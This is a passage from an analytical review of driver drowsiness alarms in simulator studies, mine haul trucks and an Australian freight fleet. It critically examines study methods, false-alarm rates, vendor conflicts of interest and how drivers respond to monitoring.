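The same experiment gives some evidence that alerts help drivers who carry on. Gaspar and colleagues conclude that the combined system reduced lane departures and that the lane warning alone did not. But the evidence for a difference between the two systems is weak, because their lane departure rates were almost the same and their p-values against the group without alerts were 0.049 and 0.061, either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. The PERCLOS figures are better evidence that the drowsiness alert added a benefit.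 However, PERCLOS did not differ significantly between the groups in the minute before each rest area, when drivers were deciding whether to stop.

An earlier experiment in the same simulator had a similar result over shorter distances. In *Evaluating driver drowsiness countermeasures*, Gaspar, Brown and colleagues compared 48 young adults who had one of six kinds of drowsiness alert with 24 who had none, on 45-minute night drives. Those with alerts kept a steadier lane position. They also had fewer lane departures while visibly drowsy, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Alerts that became more urgent in stages worked better than a single alert, mainly in the early morning. The drivers did not rate themselves as significantly less sleepy afterwards, so they may have been driving better without being much more awake.

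The most favourable evidence from ordinary driving comes from *Real-time driver drowsiness feedback improves driver alertness and self-reported driving performance* (Aidman, Chadunow and colleagues, 2015). Fifteen Australian Army Reserve members wore glasses that measured their blinks on duty and on their commutes for four to eight weeks. For about half that time, a dashboard display showed them their drowsiness score. Across 419 drives with the display and 385 without it, drivers had lower drowsiness scores and rated their own alertness and driving higher when they could see the display. The effect was small and varied with the time of day, but it remained after the researchers accounted for time of day and length of drive. Peaks in drowsiness were also fewer and shorter.

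This evidence has several weaknesses. According to the study's entry in ANZCTR (2013), a register of clinical trials in Australia and New Zealand, the researchers did not randomise the order of conditions, and the drivers knew which condition they were in. The drowsiness scores came from the device whose display the drivers were watching, and the drivers judged their own driving. The registered outcomes did not include rest breaks, so the study cannot show whether anyone stopped sooner. Aidman and colleagues leave open whether the information itself helped or whether any occasional stimulus would have woken the drivers up a little.

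Drivers tend to like these warnings after a short trial. In *Evaluation of a sleepiness warning system* (2009), 40 people drove 110 km on a test track between midnight and 5 a.m., 30 of them with a warning that combined sound, belt vibration and speech. The warnings depended on an observer's judgement of the driver, which avoided many of the errors of an automatic detector. About 85% of those asked thought the warning had made them more awake, 55% said it had helped them stay awake, and nobody thought it had come too early. Being more awake is also a reason to keep driving, and these answers do not show whether the drivers would have stopped on a real road.

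### Rousing oneself or keeping the device quiet

Mallis, Maislin and colleagues (2000), in *Biobehavioral Responses to Drowsy Driving Alarms and Alerting Stimuli*, looked more closely at how drivers respond to feedback. Sixteen men from a Pittsburgh trucking company, 15 of them regular night drivers, each made two 200-mile drives in a truck simulator, usually straight after a night shift. On one drive they had feedback from a PERCLOS monitor. Two rows of lights, from green through yellow to red, showed PERCLOS over the last minute and last three minutes. A chime sounded when the three-minute figure rose past 12%. If it stayed high, for instance above 10% for two minutes or above 25% for 30 seconds, the driver got either a recorded voice telling him to take corrective action or a burst of peppermint scent with a buzzer.

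Feedback helped mainly on the second half of the drive, when the men were sleepiest. They set off fewer alarms than the monitor would have given them on the drive without feedback, and they left their lane less often. They also stretched more and tended to rub their faces and necks more. The report's abstract attributes this to drivers sensing that an alarm was coming and rousing themselves until the indicator fell.

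One interpretation is that the device worked as intended, and drivers who could see their drowsiness rising noticed it earlier, did something about it and steered better. The less favourable interpretation is that drivers learned to avoid setting off the warning. Rubbing the face, like opening a window in the US field trial, has at most a brief effect on alertness, so a driver who fidgets whenever the lights approach yellow could suppress the warning for hours while becoming more tired. Like the field trial's device, the monitor also recorded a turned head as closed eyes, so drivers could have reduced the reading by facing forward.

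The report's analysis of timing does not support the abstract's explanation. For each driver, Mallis and colleagues counted movements per minute while the light was green and used that rate to predict how many he would make while it was yellow or red. With feedback, the men moved more throughout the drive, but no more than predicted in the yellow and red minutes. While the light was green on the return leg, the median was 0.67 movements a minute with feedback and 0.51 without. Mallis and colleagues conclude that feedback made drivers generally more active rather than prompting them at particular moments.

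However, this comparison cannot rule out that drivers moved to prevent alarms. They would have done so while the light was still green, so the analysis would have counted those movements as ordinary behaviour. It would have been better to examine the minute or two before each rise in PERCLOS.

Any gain in alertness seems to have been short-lived. Drivers rated themselves as less sleepy after driving with feedback than after driving without it, but the difference disappeared after a ten-minute reaction test. They had as many lapses on that test after driving with feedback as after driving without it.

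None of the 16 men took a rest break on either drive, with or without feedback. Five stopped for personal hygiene, each for less than three minutes. This result is weak evidence about real roads, because the researchers had banned naps and caffeine and paid the drivers to finish on time. Some drivers avoided stopping because a break without sleep or coffee seemed pointless. Mallis and colleagues add that the benefits might have come from the novelty of the device, since each man used it for only one drive.

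### Knowing about drowsiness and stopping for it

A drowsiness warning can only change a driver's decision if the driver doesn't already know they are drowsy. *Drowsiness and Decision Making* (2023), a fact sheet from AAA, the American motoring organisation, describes a night drive in a simulator. The route was 150 miles long, with a rest area every 20 miles, according to the trade magazine Work Truck. Even when drivers rated themselves as extremely drowsy, they passed up more than 75% of their chances to take a break.

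In *Can we convince tired drivers to take a break from driving?*, Williamson, Friswell and colleagues tested whether money would change tired drivers' decisions about taking a break. They had 90 people sleep for about five hours and then drive a dull 201 km route in a simulator in the afternoon. Everyone expected $100 at the end. One group would lose $20 for every crash, road departure or centreline crossing, another would lose $20 for every minute over two hours, and a third had no further incentive.

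| Result for each group of 30 | No incentive | Penalty for unsafe driving | Penalty for lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who stopped | 37% | 40% | 7% |
| Average number of stops | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average total time stopped | 129 seconds | 41 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Average lane edge touches | 86 | 30 | 55 |

In the study by Williamson and colleagues, people with a safety incentive stopped much more often than people under time pressure, but about as often as people with no incentive, and for less time. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that drivers will take breaks if they have a reason to. The 12 drivers in the safety group who stopped did so for an average of about 100 seconds in total, which is too short for a nap. Williamson and colleagues tentatively suggest in their conference slides that strategic breaks explain this group's better driving.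 Extra concentration seems a more likely explanation, since 18 of the 30 never stopped.

Time pressure had the clearest effect. It almost eliminated stopping, although all three groups became equally sleepy. Williamson and colleagues point out that professional drivers already have incentives to keep going. The experiment did not test an alarm, but a tone prompted drivers to rate their sleepiness every 200 seconds. Despite this regular reminder of how tired they were, 28 of 30 people under time pressure drove straight through.

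A sleepiness check before a trip may be more useful than an alert during it, because someone can still change the plan. The Australian motoring organisation NRMA (2025) reports that researchers at three Australian institutions compared detection devices and drivers' responses to them, and recommended both a sleepiness test before setting out and cameras that detect eyelid closure.

### Whether drivers take more risks because they have an alarm

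Risk compensation means responding to a safety device by accepting more danger elsewhere, which cancels some or all of the protection. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses anti-lock brakes as its main example. In early tests, drivers braked from a set speed, and the brakes shortened stopping distances on wet surfaces. When drivers on a test track could choose their own speed, they went slightly faster after practising with the new brakes, and their emergency stops were no shorter. Insurance claims did not differ significantly between cars from the last model year without the brakes and the first with them. The article warns that collision warnings could similarly encourage a tired driver to keep going.

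The drowsiness experiments have not found that drivers treat the alarm as protection. Drivers who had it did not take fewer or later breaks in either the closed-track study or the 2023 simulator study. But simulator studies have the same weakness as the early brake tests. The researchers decided when each drive began and how far it went, so drivers could not respond to having an alarm by setting out at midnight instead of sleeping first, which is where compensation would do the most harm.

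Drivers also need time to learn to trust a device. *The Concept of Behavioural Adaptation*, a paper on lane departure warnings, suggests that drivers may adapt their behaviour most to the systems they trust. A driver who has used a warning for one night has little experience on which to base that trust. The 46-truck field trial lasted for weeks, but its alarm was wrong so often that few drivers had good reason to rely on it. The army study had a longer exposure than the simulator tests but did not measure breaks.

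The most direct sign of overreliance in these experiments comes from the 2023 survey, in which one of the 24 men with the drowsiness alert said he had begun to use it to judge whether he was too drowsy to continue. With a sample that small, the true share of such drivers could be anywhere from well under 1% to a fifth. To find out, researchers would need to give drivers an accurate alarm for months, let them choose when to set out, and record how much they slept beforehand and how often they stopped.

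## Drowsiness alarms in mine haul trucks

In open-cut mines, unlike in the track and simulator studies, the same drivers use the same alarm for months, on roads that their employer owns. Mines also took an early interest in these devices. In 1999, well before the US trial of 46 trucks began, the Australian coal industry's research programme commissioned a review of technology for monitoring drivers in open-cut mines (Mabbott, 2000). *New technologies for measurement of operator fatigue* (Henry, 2007) reports that by 2007 the Mt Keith mine had finished a second round of trials of Optalert, a system that monitors the eyes, and that the mine's owner, BHP Billiton, was considering it for all its open pits. The trade magazine Mining Technology reports a survey in which 42.3% of companies had either fully introduced fatigue detection or invested considerably in it.

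### Why mines wanted them

Haul truck drivers repeatedly carry rock from a shovel to a dump or crusher, usually for 10 to 12 hours a shift, and the mine runs all night. At a gold mine in Kalgoorlie, Western Australia, drivers in one trial worked 14 consecutive 12-hour night shifts, had a day off, and then worked 13 day shifts. The trucks move slowly and the route hardly changes. In *The Experience and Management of Fatigue* (Drews, Rogers and colleagues, 2020), haul truck drivers reported that they sometimes reached the top of a climb with no memory of part of it.

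Haul trucks are so heavy that a short lapse can kill. The Komatsu model in a study described in TimminsToday's *Wearables aiding mine truck drivers in battling on the job fatigue* carries 100 tons, and some trucks are much larger. Nobody has a good count of the accidents that drowsiness causes. Fatigue Science's *Readi Reduces Fatigue Camera Alarms by 50% at Major Copper Mine*, a vendor's white paper, cites a Caterpillar study that attributed 65% of haul truck accidents to fatigue, but Caterpillar sells a fatigue camera. By contrast, the Queensland Government's *Fatigue management in the Queensland mining industry* concludes that official figures for fatigue incidents are probably too low.

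A mine can also act on an alarm more easily than a freight company can, because its control room can reach every truck by radio and drivers can pull into a parking area on the site. Lane departure warnings, which many road fleets use, help little in a pit because haul roads rarely have painted lines.

### A reaction test in the cab

Mabbott, who led the 1999 review for the research company ARRB, later developed a device for haul trucks that tested the driver's reactions throughout the shift (Mabbott, 2002). Whenever the truck was moving forward, the driver had to answer signals by choosing left or right, and a slow or wrong answer brought the next signal sooner. Warnings went to the driver and, by radio link to the control room, to the supervisor.

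Mabbott's doctoral thesis at Murdoch University, *Monitoring device for early warning signs of operator fatigue* (2005), reports trials in three open-cut mines and a driving simulator. Drivers who reacted more slowly also closed their eyes more. Judged by eye closure, the device gave few false alarms and missed few bouts of tiredness.

"Few" is hard to interpret without a count. The main trial, at the Kalgoorlie mine, covered more than 3,500 hours of driving, and a device that gave one false alarm every 50 hours would have given 70 in that time. Eye closure also suited the device as a reference, since a driver whose eyes are shut cannot see the signal. Mabbott was evaluating a device he had developed himself.

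The Kalgoorlie trial involved 24 drivers (Mabbott, *Operator Fatigue Through Nightshifts*, 2003) and eight trucks (*Driver Fatigue Through Nightshifts in Succession*, 2005). A coal industry health and safety trust paid for it. Mabbott concluded that time of day and drivers' habits outside work affected fatigue at least as much as hours at the wheel did. If so, much of the remedy lies in rosters and sleep at home, which an alarm in the cab cannot change.

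Trials like these can mislead a mine that is deciding what to buy. Bongers and Fisher (2016) warn that a small trial is a poor way to judge accuracy or acceptance. Drivers new to monitoring may also change their habits during a trial to arrive fit for work, so the mine underestimates how tired they normally are.

### Caterpillar's comparisons

Edwards, Sirois and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Fatigue Management Technologies Using Weighted Feature Matrix Method*, compared products without testing them. They found 35 technologies, narrowed them to 22 that might suit heavy mining equipment, and gathered information from users, vendors and published reports. They and outside experts then scored each product on 93 features in 16 categories, such as sensor type, accuracy and operator acceptance. Each feature scored between 0 and 1, and one that the maker might add later could still score above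 0. The experts weighted the features by importance for general use, and a global mining company supplied a second set of weights for mines.

The same six products scored highest with both sets of weights: four that tracked the eyes and two that tracked the vehicle. With the mining weights, two lane-tracking systems dropped into the bottom group and two pre-shift fitness tests rose out of it. Head-nod sensors, worn on the head, consistently scored so badly that Edwards and colleagues advised against using them in any industry.

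The matrix helped mines rule out products that would not work in a pit, but it was a poor guide to accuracy. The camera from the US trial of 46 trucks, where 19 out of 20 of its alerts were false, ranked in the middle group under the general weights, ahead of the head-nod sensors and the fitness tests. The matrix's six authors all worked for Caterpillar, which makes haul trucks, or for Circadian Technologies, a fatigue consultancy, though the outside experts had no known conflicts of interest.

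Caterpillar published its own technology review in 2008, written by the same six people and a researcher from the University of Applied Sciences in Schmalkalden, Germany. In it, a head-nod sensor produced many false alarms. Rough haul roads may be part of the reason, because a jolt moves a driver's head much as a nod does.

### The dispute over PERCLOS

Members of the same team, including Trutschel and Sirois, then argued in *PERCLOS: An Alertness Measure of the Past* that eyelid closure, the measure on which most fatigue cameras relied, contains much less information about alertness than brain activity does. This contradicts the 1998 experiment by Dinges and colleagues, in which PERCLOS performed best.

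Trutschel and colleagues had 16 young volunteers drive a simulator through the night in eight sessions, while three commercial cameras recorded their eyes and electrodes recorded brain activity and eye movement. The volunteers rated their sleepiness every two minutes. The researchers trained a set of neural networks to sort stretches of the recordings into "alert" and "fatigued", a task in which random guessing would be wrong half the time. They labelled the stretches using either the volunteers' ratings or how much the car wandered in its lane.

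| Signal | Share of stretches sorted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Brain activity and eye movement from electrodes | 13% against self-ratings, 10% against lane position |
| PERCLOS from the cameras | 26 to 35% |

The cameras' complete eye-tracking signal did better than PERCLOS but worse than the electrodes. Trutschel and colleagues therefore advise camera makers to stop reducing everything their devices record to one number.

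That advice is sensible, but the reported error rates are probably too low. The researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest error on the test data, which makes the results look better than they would on new data. They also divided the data at random and do not say that they kept each volunteer's recordings together, so the networks may have been tested on people whose recordings were also used to train them. The electrodes sat at nine places on the head, with more around the eyes, which is far more equipment than a headband. None of the volunteers was a mine driver. The disagreement with Dinges and colleagues may also come partly from the choice of reference, because one team compared its signals with lapses on a reaction test and the other with self-ratings and steering.

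Even the best error rate, 10%, would be poor for an alarm. It came from stretches of about two and a half minutes, and a 12-hour shift contains 288 of them. If the error rate were the same for a driver who was awake all shift, the system would wrongly label about 29 stretches as fatigued. Trutschel and colleagues also object that PERCLOS needs more than half a minute of data and so cannot prevent a crash caused by a microsleep, but the same objection applies to their own electrode signals, which worked best over 50 seconds or more.

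### Three alerts at the Cortez mine

Barrick Gold's Cortez mine in Nevada tried headbands that read brain activity from the forehead and fit inside a hard hat. According to an undated account by the National Mining Association, the US industry's trade body, 20 to 25 drivers wore them on each shift. A monitor in the cab showed a new reading every two to three minutes and alerted a driver whose fatigue was high. If a driver had three high-fatigue alerts without taking a break, the system alerted a supervisor, who could assess whether the driver was fit to continue. The account gives no results. When it was written, the mine was still deciding whether to extend the system to the whole site.

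Road freight operators in Australia also have escalation rules. The Cortez rule is attractive for drivers because the first two alerts go only to them, and a driver who responds by resting never hears from the supervisor. The supervisor gets fewer calls, mostly about drivers who had chances to stop and didn't.

How many of those calls are false depends heavily on the headband's accuracy. Suppose a wakeful driver gets an average of one false high-fatigue alert per 12-hour shift, and the alerts come at random. In a shift without a break, about 8% of drivers would reach three alerts, or two drivers out of 25. If every driver took one break halfway through and the count restarted, about 3% would. With an average of two false alerts per shift and no break, about a third would reach three, and the supervisor would have eight people to assess.

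However, false alerts probably come in clusters. They did in the US field trial, and a badly fitting headband might give a false alert at every reading until the driver adjusts it. Requiring three alerts filters out occasional errors but not a persistent fault.

The rule also delays help for a driver who really is falling asleep. The third alert comes four to six minutes after the first if every reading sets one off, but it could take hours if the readings vary. A driver can also avoid a call by taking a break too short to make a difference, unless the mine sets a minimum length.

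### When a true alarm is unwelcome

A Fatigue Science white paper describes the problems that drowsiness alarms caused at a copper mine in Central America. The haul trucks had Caterpillar's camera system, and the mine considered the number of alarms unacceptable. False alarms interrupted work unnecessarily, and true alarms were also a problem because stopping a truck partway through its haul cycle was highly disruptive.

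The mine then added Fatigue Science's own product, Readi, which forecasts fatigue from sleep data. Supervisors get the forecast at the start of the shift, so they can schedule extra breaks or move a tired driver to a less critical task before any alarm sounds.

| Camera fatigue events per month | January to July 2022, before Readi | October, after Readi |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 12.3 | 5 |
| Day shift | 7.9 | 5 |
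| All shifts | 20.1 | 10 |

Fatigue Science credits Readi with halving the events. The comparison has no control group, and it compares a seven-month average with a single month. If events on the day shift came at random at the old rate, a month with five or fewer would occur about one time in five. The fall at night is harder to attribute to chance, but changes in staffing, production or camera settings could also have caused it. The text dates the later month to October 2023, but the charts are labelled 2022.

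The table is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about disruption. If each of the 20 events a month had stopped a truck for half an hour, the mine would have lost ten truck-hours a month, which is very little for a large site. The white paper describes these events as microsleeps and drowsiness, so the count appears to leave out false alarms. Either there were far more false alarms than counted events, or one stopped truck held up many others. The white paper does not say which. Fatigue Science sells an alternative to waiting for the camera, so it benefits if alarms look expensive.

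Still, a supervisor might understandably not welcome a true alarm. If a truck carried 100 tons and made three trips an hour, stopping it for half an hour would lose 150 tons of production, and more if the shovel stood idle or the truck blocked a ramp. That loss is certain and shows up in the shift's production figures. The crash that stopping might prevent probably would not have happened that night anyway, and nobody would record it as prevented.

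A supervisor in this position has an incentive to believe a driver who says he is fine, or to let him finish the load and rest at the next scheduled break. False alarms make both choices easier to defend, because the supervisor can point to earlier stops that turned out to be unnecessary. More accurate cameras would weaken that defense, but stopping a truck would still reduce production. A mine could reduce the pressure by keeping spare drivers on the night shift or by not counting fatigue stops against the supervisor's production target.

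A forecast allows breaks to be planned, which disrupts the haul cycle less than sudden stops. But it also creates a new risk of overreliance, because a supervisor with a list of drivers expected to be tired that night may pay less attention to an alarm from a driver who is not on it.

### What drivers told the University of Utah

Most of these evaluations come from people who made, sold or bought the devices. Drews and colleagues at the University of Utah, with support from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, instead interviewed just over 40 haul truck drivers at two mines in the western United States. They held eight focus groups of about an hour each. The drivers had experience with a brain-activity headband and a PERCLOS camera.

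Drivers called the headband a "joke cap". One said it gave him poor readings when he was wide awake. Another forgot to take it off before sleeping for 20 minutes, and it never sounded. The batteries needed changing several times a shift, and drivers sometimes had to restart the system. The only advantage one man saw was that he would rather wear the headband than have a camera pointed at him.

The camera gave false alarms when drivers looked at their side mirrors or at something inside the cab, so they avoided looking at the mirrors. The US field trial did not establish whether drivers reacted this way to a similar fault. In a pit where large trucks work alongside smaller vehicles, drivers who stop using their mirrors may increase the risk of a collision while the device guards against drowsiness.

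Drivers also did not know who reviewed the recordings or when a fatigue event would lead to punishment. In a 2015 presentation, Caterpillar assured drivers that managers can see only the video linked to a fatigue or distraction event. This addresses the fear of constant surveillance but does not explain what happens to a driver after an event. Some drivers also did not feel free to ask for the extra breaks that the mines allowed.

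Focus groups attract people with strong views, and the story of the 20-minute sleep comes from one person. The complaints do not measure how often the devices were wrong, but they explain why some drivers had stopped treating the alarms as information about their own drowsiness.

### Trust and action at four mines

*Exploring Fatigue Management of Haul Truck Drivers Through a Socio-Technical Perspective* (Lee, 2022), a master's thesis from the same group, reports a larger, anonymous survey of 302 drivers at four mines. Drivers ranked five options by preference.

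| Option | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 146 | 42 |
| Wrist-worn sleep tracker | 63 | 59 |
| Camera | 23 | 144 |
| Combination of systems | 19 | 77 |
| Brain-activity headband | 10 | 139 |

Only 33 of the 302 drivers ranked a camera or a headband first. The results mostly describe one remote mine, which supplied 233 of the drivers. It used cameras according to most of the thesis, though one passage contradicts this. At that mine, 69% of drivers thought new monitoring technology would do nothing to reduce fatigue. At the mine that used headbands, 29% thought so, and about half thought the technology would be moderately effective. Safety staff and supervisors handed out the forms, which may have discouraged some criticism, but many drivers were critical anyway.

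Experienced drivers were the least keen on monitoring. Of those with more than 15 years of professional driving, 79% preferred none, compared with 25% of those with less than a year. Lee suggests that drivers develop their own ways of managing fatigue and do not want to depend on a system. Experienced drivers may also have heard more false alarms.

Drivers preferred the wrist tracker even though it records their sleep at home. Lee attributes this to the tracker being less intrusive than a camera. Another reason may be that it does not shake the seat or stop the truck.

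Drivers rated a short nap, a quick break to move around, and music or the radio as the best remedies for tiredness. They rated stimulant medication poorly, although some in the focus groups said they used caffeine pills or prescription drugs such as Ritalin and Adderall. At the headband mine, 96% wanted permission to take a long break when exceptionally tired. At the remote mine, 60% favoured more frequent short breaks, and nearly half said the long commute made fatigue hard to manage. Many asked for the return of company buses so they could sleep on the way. An alarm helps drivers get the extra rest they want only if the mine lets them stop when it sounds.

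### A smartwatch test from 2026

The Utah group has since tried smartwatches, which drivers might accept more readily. Talebi, Rogers and Drews (2026) gave them to 46 haul truck drivers at three mines. Every hour or two, during a pause in work, the watch prompted drivers to rate their sleepiness and then timed their reactions to 20 colour changes on its screen. Reactions averaged 573 milliseconds between 2 and 5 a.m. and 546 milliseconds during most of the rest of the day.

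This university study of ordinary shifts tested a periodic check, not an alarm, and a test every hour or two cannot catch a microsleep. When cleaning the data, Talebi and colleagues also removed about a third of the records, including every response slower than 1.25 seconds, the ones most likely to come from a driver who had briefly nodded off. The remaining slowdown of about 5% is small compared with the ordinary variation between responses.

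Other results are harder to reconcile. Drivers' reactions slowed by about 6% on day shifts and only 3% on night shifts, compared with a test taken just before the shift. An earlier paper by the group, *IoT-Enabled Wearable Fatigue-Tracking System for Mine Operators* (2023), used data from the same period and reported the fastest reactions between 1 and 4 a.m. This is nearly the opposite of the 2026 finding and may be an error. The 2023 paper also describes validating fatigue monitors as a remaining challenge.

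Talebi and colleagues propose a cut-off of 590 milliseconds for high fatigue, but they derived it from one driver and offer it only as an example. To use the watch as an alarm, a mine would have to set a threshold for each driver and decide, as with the camera and the headband, whether to stop the truck when the driver crossed it.

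## An Australian freight fleet with and without calls to the company

At the Cortez mine, a supervisor heard about a tired driver only after three alerts. A large Australian freight company involved its managers much sooner, by having a monitoring centre report each verified event to its dispatchers. In 2017, researchers at Monash University and a co-author from Seeing Machines, which makes the camera, published an analysis of the company's records. The records cover 342 trucks that drove 79.8 million km in about 1.1 million hours, mostly between 2011 and 2015.

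The company introduced the system in three phases. At first, the cameras recorded events without warning anyone. The company then switched on the cab alerts, and later added calls from the monitoring centre. The researchers used these phases to estimate the effect of the cab alerts and the additional effect of the employer's involvement.

### From a closed eye to a phone call

The dashboard camera used infrared light that could pass through most sunglasses. Its software, trained on recordings of more than 500 verified drowsy drivers, analysed the driver's eyelids, pupils and head position. When it detected an event, the driver heard a tone or the words "fatigue detected", and the seat vibrated once a second for four seconds.

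The truck also sent the event to the vendor's monitoring centre, where a trained reviewer watched a three-second video and checked the truck's speed, location and acceleration. An event counted as fatigue only if the driver's eyes had been closed for at least 1.5 seconds. The reviewer could tell closed eyes from a glance at the lap, but could learn little from three seconds of video about how the driver had looked over the previous ten minutes.

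In the third phase, the centre told the company's dispatchers about each verified event. A dispatcher could then talk to the driver, recommend a break or send someone to take over. The researchers had no record of what the dispatchers did.

The cab alert sounded before the reviewer had checked the event, so it also sounded for events that the centre then judged false. The designers accepted this because a head dropping towards the lap could mean either sleep or phone use. The researchers do not report how many of these false alarms there were, although the centre had classified every clip. The number matters to drivers. In Heavy Duty Trucking, the chief executive of the vendor, Seeing Machines, describes a system that "only activates when required" as very important for driver adoption.

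### Verified events fell by 66%, then by 94%

| | Silent baseline | Cab alerts | Cab alerts and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified events per 1,000 hours | 56 | 17.87 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Chance of an event in the first three hours | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Estimated reduction in events, whole fleet | | 66.2% | 94.4% |
| Estimated reduction, 16 trucks present in all phases | | 68.8% | 97% |

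The estimated reductions come from a statistical model that allows for repeated trips by the same truck. The raw rates in the first row give reductions of 68% and 98%. Adding the calls cut the remaining events by about 83%, so the employer's involvement seems to have mattered a great deal.

In the silent baseline, the average event lasted 2.51 seconds, during which a truck travelled about 37 metres. With the cab alerts on, events were about 0.2 seconds shorter. When the calls were added, the difference from the baseline was no longer statistically significant. The alarm therefore did little to shorten an eye closure that had already begun.

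Almost all of the improvement came from more trips having no event. The share of trips with an event fell by 65% when the alerts were turned on, nearly as much as the number of events did. An alert cannot prevent the eye closure that triggers it, so waking drivers up cannot explain most of this fall, and something must have changed before the first event of the trip.

Drivers who expected the seat to shake may have slept more beforehand or stopped earlier. They may also have fought harder to keep their eyes open, as the Pittsburgh truck drivers may have done in the simulator. Expecting a phone call from a dispatcher would give them more reason to do any of these things. Changes unrelated to the alarm, such as new rosters or different drivers, could also have prevented first events.

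These explanations have different consequences for safety. A driver who sleeps longer is safer all night, but one who strains to keep his eyes open can still react slowly, and this system would not detect it.

### What else could have caused the fall

The study had no control group and compared later periods with an earlier one. Because the company fitted the cameras gradually, it could have left the alerts off in some trucks while others had them. Without that comparison, any steady improvement over those years would look like an effect of the alerts, and then like a larger effect of the calls.

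In a controlled trial of a different in-vehicle monitor, lights warned drivers about harsh manoeuvres. The drivers' risky behaviour declined, but it also declined in the control group, and the difference was not significant. Only lights combined with coaching by supervisors did clearly better than no feedback. The trial supports the Australian finding that the employer's involvement helps, but it weakens the case for crediting the whole 66% to the cab alert.

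The company already had satellite tracking, speed management, driver education and health plans, and it introduced new information on fatigue and health in 2011, just as the silent baseline began. The researchers argue that the later reductions came on top of the effects of anything already in place during the baseline. This is true of measures that worked immediately, but if drivers took a year or two to change their sleep, the benefit would have appeared in the later phases. They acknowledge that other, unspecified changes in how the company managed drivers may also have contributed to the reductions.

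The baseline rate for the fleet of 342 seems to come from only 16 trucks, because the researchers refer to the 16 trucks in the check as the vehicles involved in the baseline period. These trucks may also have been doing different work from the rest of the fleet. The baseline rates of 56 events per 1,000 hours and 1.47 per 1,000 km imply an average speed of about 38 km/h, compared with about 73 km/h for the study as a whole. The researchers say that differences in speed may reflect the wider mix of trucks and routes as the rollout continued.

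The paper's best evidence against this objection is the check on the 16 trucks, where reductions adjusted for hours driven were at least as large as the whole fleet's. The result is therefore unlikely to have come simply from adding less risky trucks. The check does not show that the 16 trucks kept the same drivers, routes or shifts for years.

Nobody outside the company knew who was driving. A few sleepy drivers may have accounted for many of the events, and if some of them left the company or moved to day work, the event rate would fall even if nobody else changed. The researchers say that the model's adjustment for each truck also accounts for its driver, but that different people may have driven the same truck. They regard the missing information as partly a strength, because they were observing a real fleet rather than running an experiment.

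The event count came from the vendor's own reviewers. During the silent baseline, confirming an event had no consequences. In the third phase, doing so led to a call to a customer, which might have made reviewers more hesitant to confirm doubtful clips. The researchers consider any such bias minimal because reviewers were trained, followed fixed rules and were closely supervised, and because the company could look at the footage. They add that a vendor who under-reported fatigue could face legal liability after a crash.

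These are reasonable points, and a shift in judgement is very unlikely to explain a fall from 56 events to 1.3. It could still have affected the measured size of the reduction, because reviewers can disagree about many clips, as they did in the US trial. A second reviewer who did not know which phase each clip came from could have tested for bias directly.

The model also included every hour the truck was moving, even when the camera could not see the driver's eyes. Some sunglasses block the camera's infrared light, and the software discards images in which it cannot track the eyelids. Drivers who wanted to avoid calls from the dispatcher would have had a reason to make their eyes harder to track. Nothing indicates that they did, but doing so would have reduced the number of recorded events without making anyone less drowsy.

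The researchers had no data on crashes, near-crashes or lane departures. They cite other research linking fatigue with crashes, which makes some safety benefit likely. But a 94% fall in long eye closures does not imply a 94% fall in fatigue crashes, because a drowsy driver can crash with open eyes.

Seeing Machines paid for the study under a contract with Monash University, and a Seeing Machines employee extracted the data. Mike Lenné, who helped conceive the study, had joined the company in 2014 as a chief scientific officer. The paper discloses all this, and the lead researcher at Monash did the statistical analysis. The company's interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, although it does not make the numbers wrong.

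### A similar result in South Africa

Two of the same researchers had already reported a study of three long-haul companies in South Africa. Lenné and Fitzharris (2016), in *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, followed 49 trucks for five months, first with silent cameras and then with alerts to both the driver and the employer. Verified events fell by 93.2%. The silent baseline rate was 2.39 events per 1,000 miles, almost the same as the 2.37 in Australia.

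The South African result makes it less likely that the Australian result was due to one company's unusual safety culture. The five-month period also left less time for rosters and staff to change. But the study used the same vendor's cameras and another before-and-after comparison. It also cannot separate the effects of the call and the alarm, because the companies switched on both together. The Australian team acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether operators with a weaker safety culture would do as well.

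### Fewer real events make each alert less believable

If the system works, drowsy episodes become rarer and precision (the share of alarms that are real) falls, so the missing count of false alarms matters more in the third phase than in the first. The table treats the verified events as the real ones and assumes, for illustration, that the cameras gave 10 false alarms per 1,000 hours throughout. In the last row, the reviewer recognises every real event but wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten.

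| | Silent baseline | Cab alerts | Cab alerts and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events per 1,000 hours | 56 | 17.87 | 1.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 hours (assumed) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Precision of the camera | 85% | 64% | 12% |
| Clips reviewed for each real event | 1.2 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Precision after human review | 98% | 95% | 57% |

The share of alerts that are correct falls from about five in six in the first column to about one in nine in the last, although the detector is the same.

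If each of the 342 trucks drove 50 hours a week, the monitoring centre would receive about 24 false alarms and three real events a day at the final event rate. A reviewer who rejected everything would be right almost 90% of the time. Reviewers are paid to look carefully, and the students in the chemical-plant experiment kept checking alarms when a similar share were real. But reviewers work whole shifts and have to judge unclear clips with no way to check the right answer.

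If a reviewer becomes too quick to reject alarms, the company is unlikely to notice. A real event that the reviewer rejects leads to no call and is not counted, so the fleet's record improves. A centre could test for this by mixing clips that experts have confirmed as real events into the ordinary stream and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

With the reviewer filtering the clips as in the table, the company would get about 39 calls a week, which a dispatcher could manage, but 17 of them would concern drivers who had been awake. A dispatcher who has woken a relief driver for nothing, or questioned an indignant driver, may respond more slowly to the next call. At the baseline event rate, nearly all the calls would have been correct, but there would have been about 975 a week, far too many for a dispatcher to discuss properly.

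The false-alarm rate could fall over time. If many false alarms came from drivers looking down at their laps, the vibrating seat might have broken the habit, and better software could remove others. But to keep precision at 85% in the third phase, the rate would have to fall from 10 per 1,000 hours to about 0.23. A company should therefore ask its vendor how many clips reviewers rejected each month, as well as how many they confirmed.

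### Monitoring centres at a larger scale

The Australian fleet's arrangement has become a commercial service. Seeing Machines sells its Guardian camera with a centre whose analysts review events around the clock and notify fleet managers within minutes when they confirm fatigue. The fleet operator then intervenes according to its own policies (Good Design Awards, *Guardian Generation 3 by Seeing Machines*, 2024).

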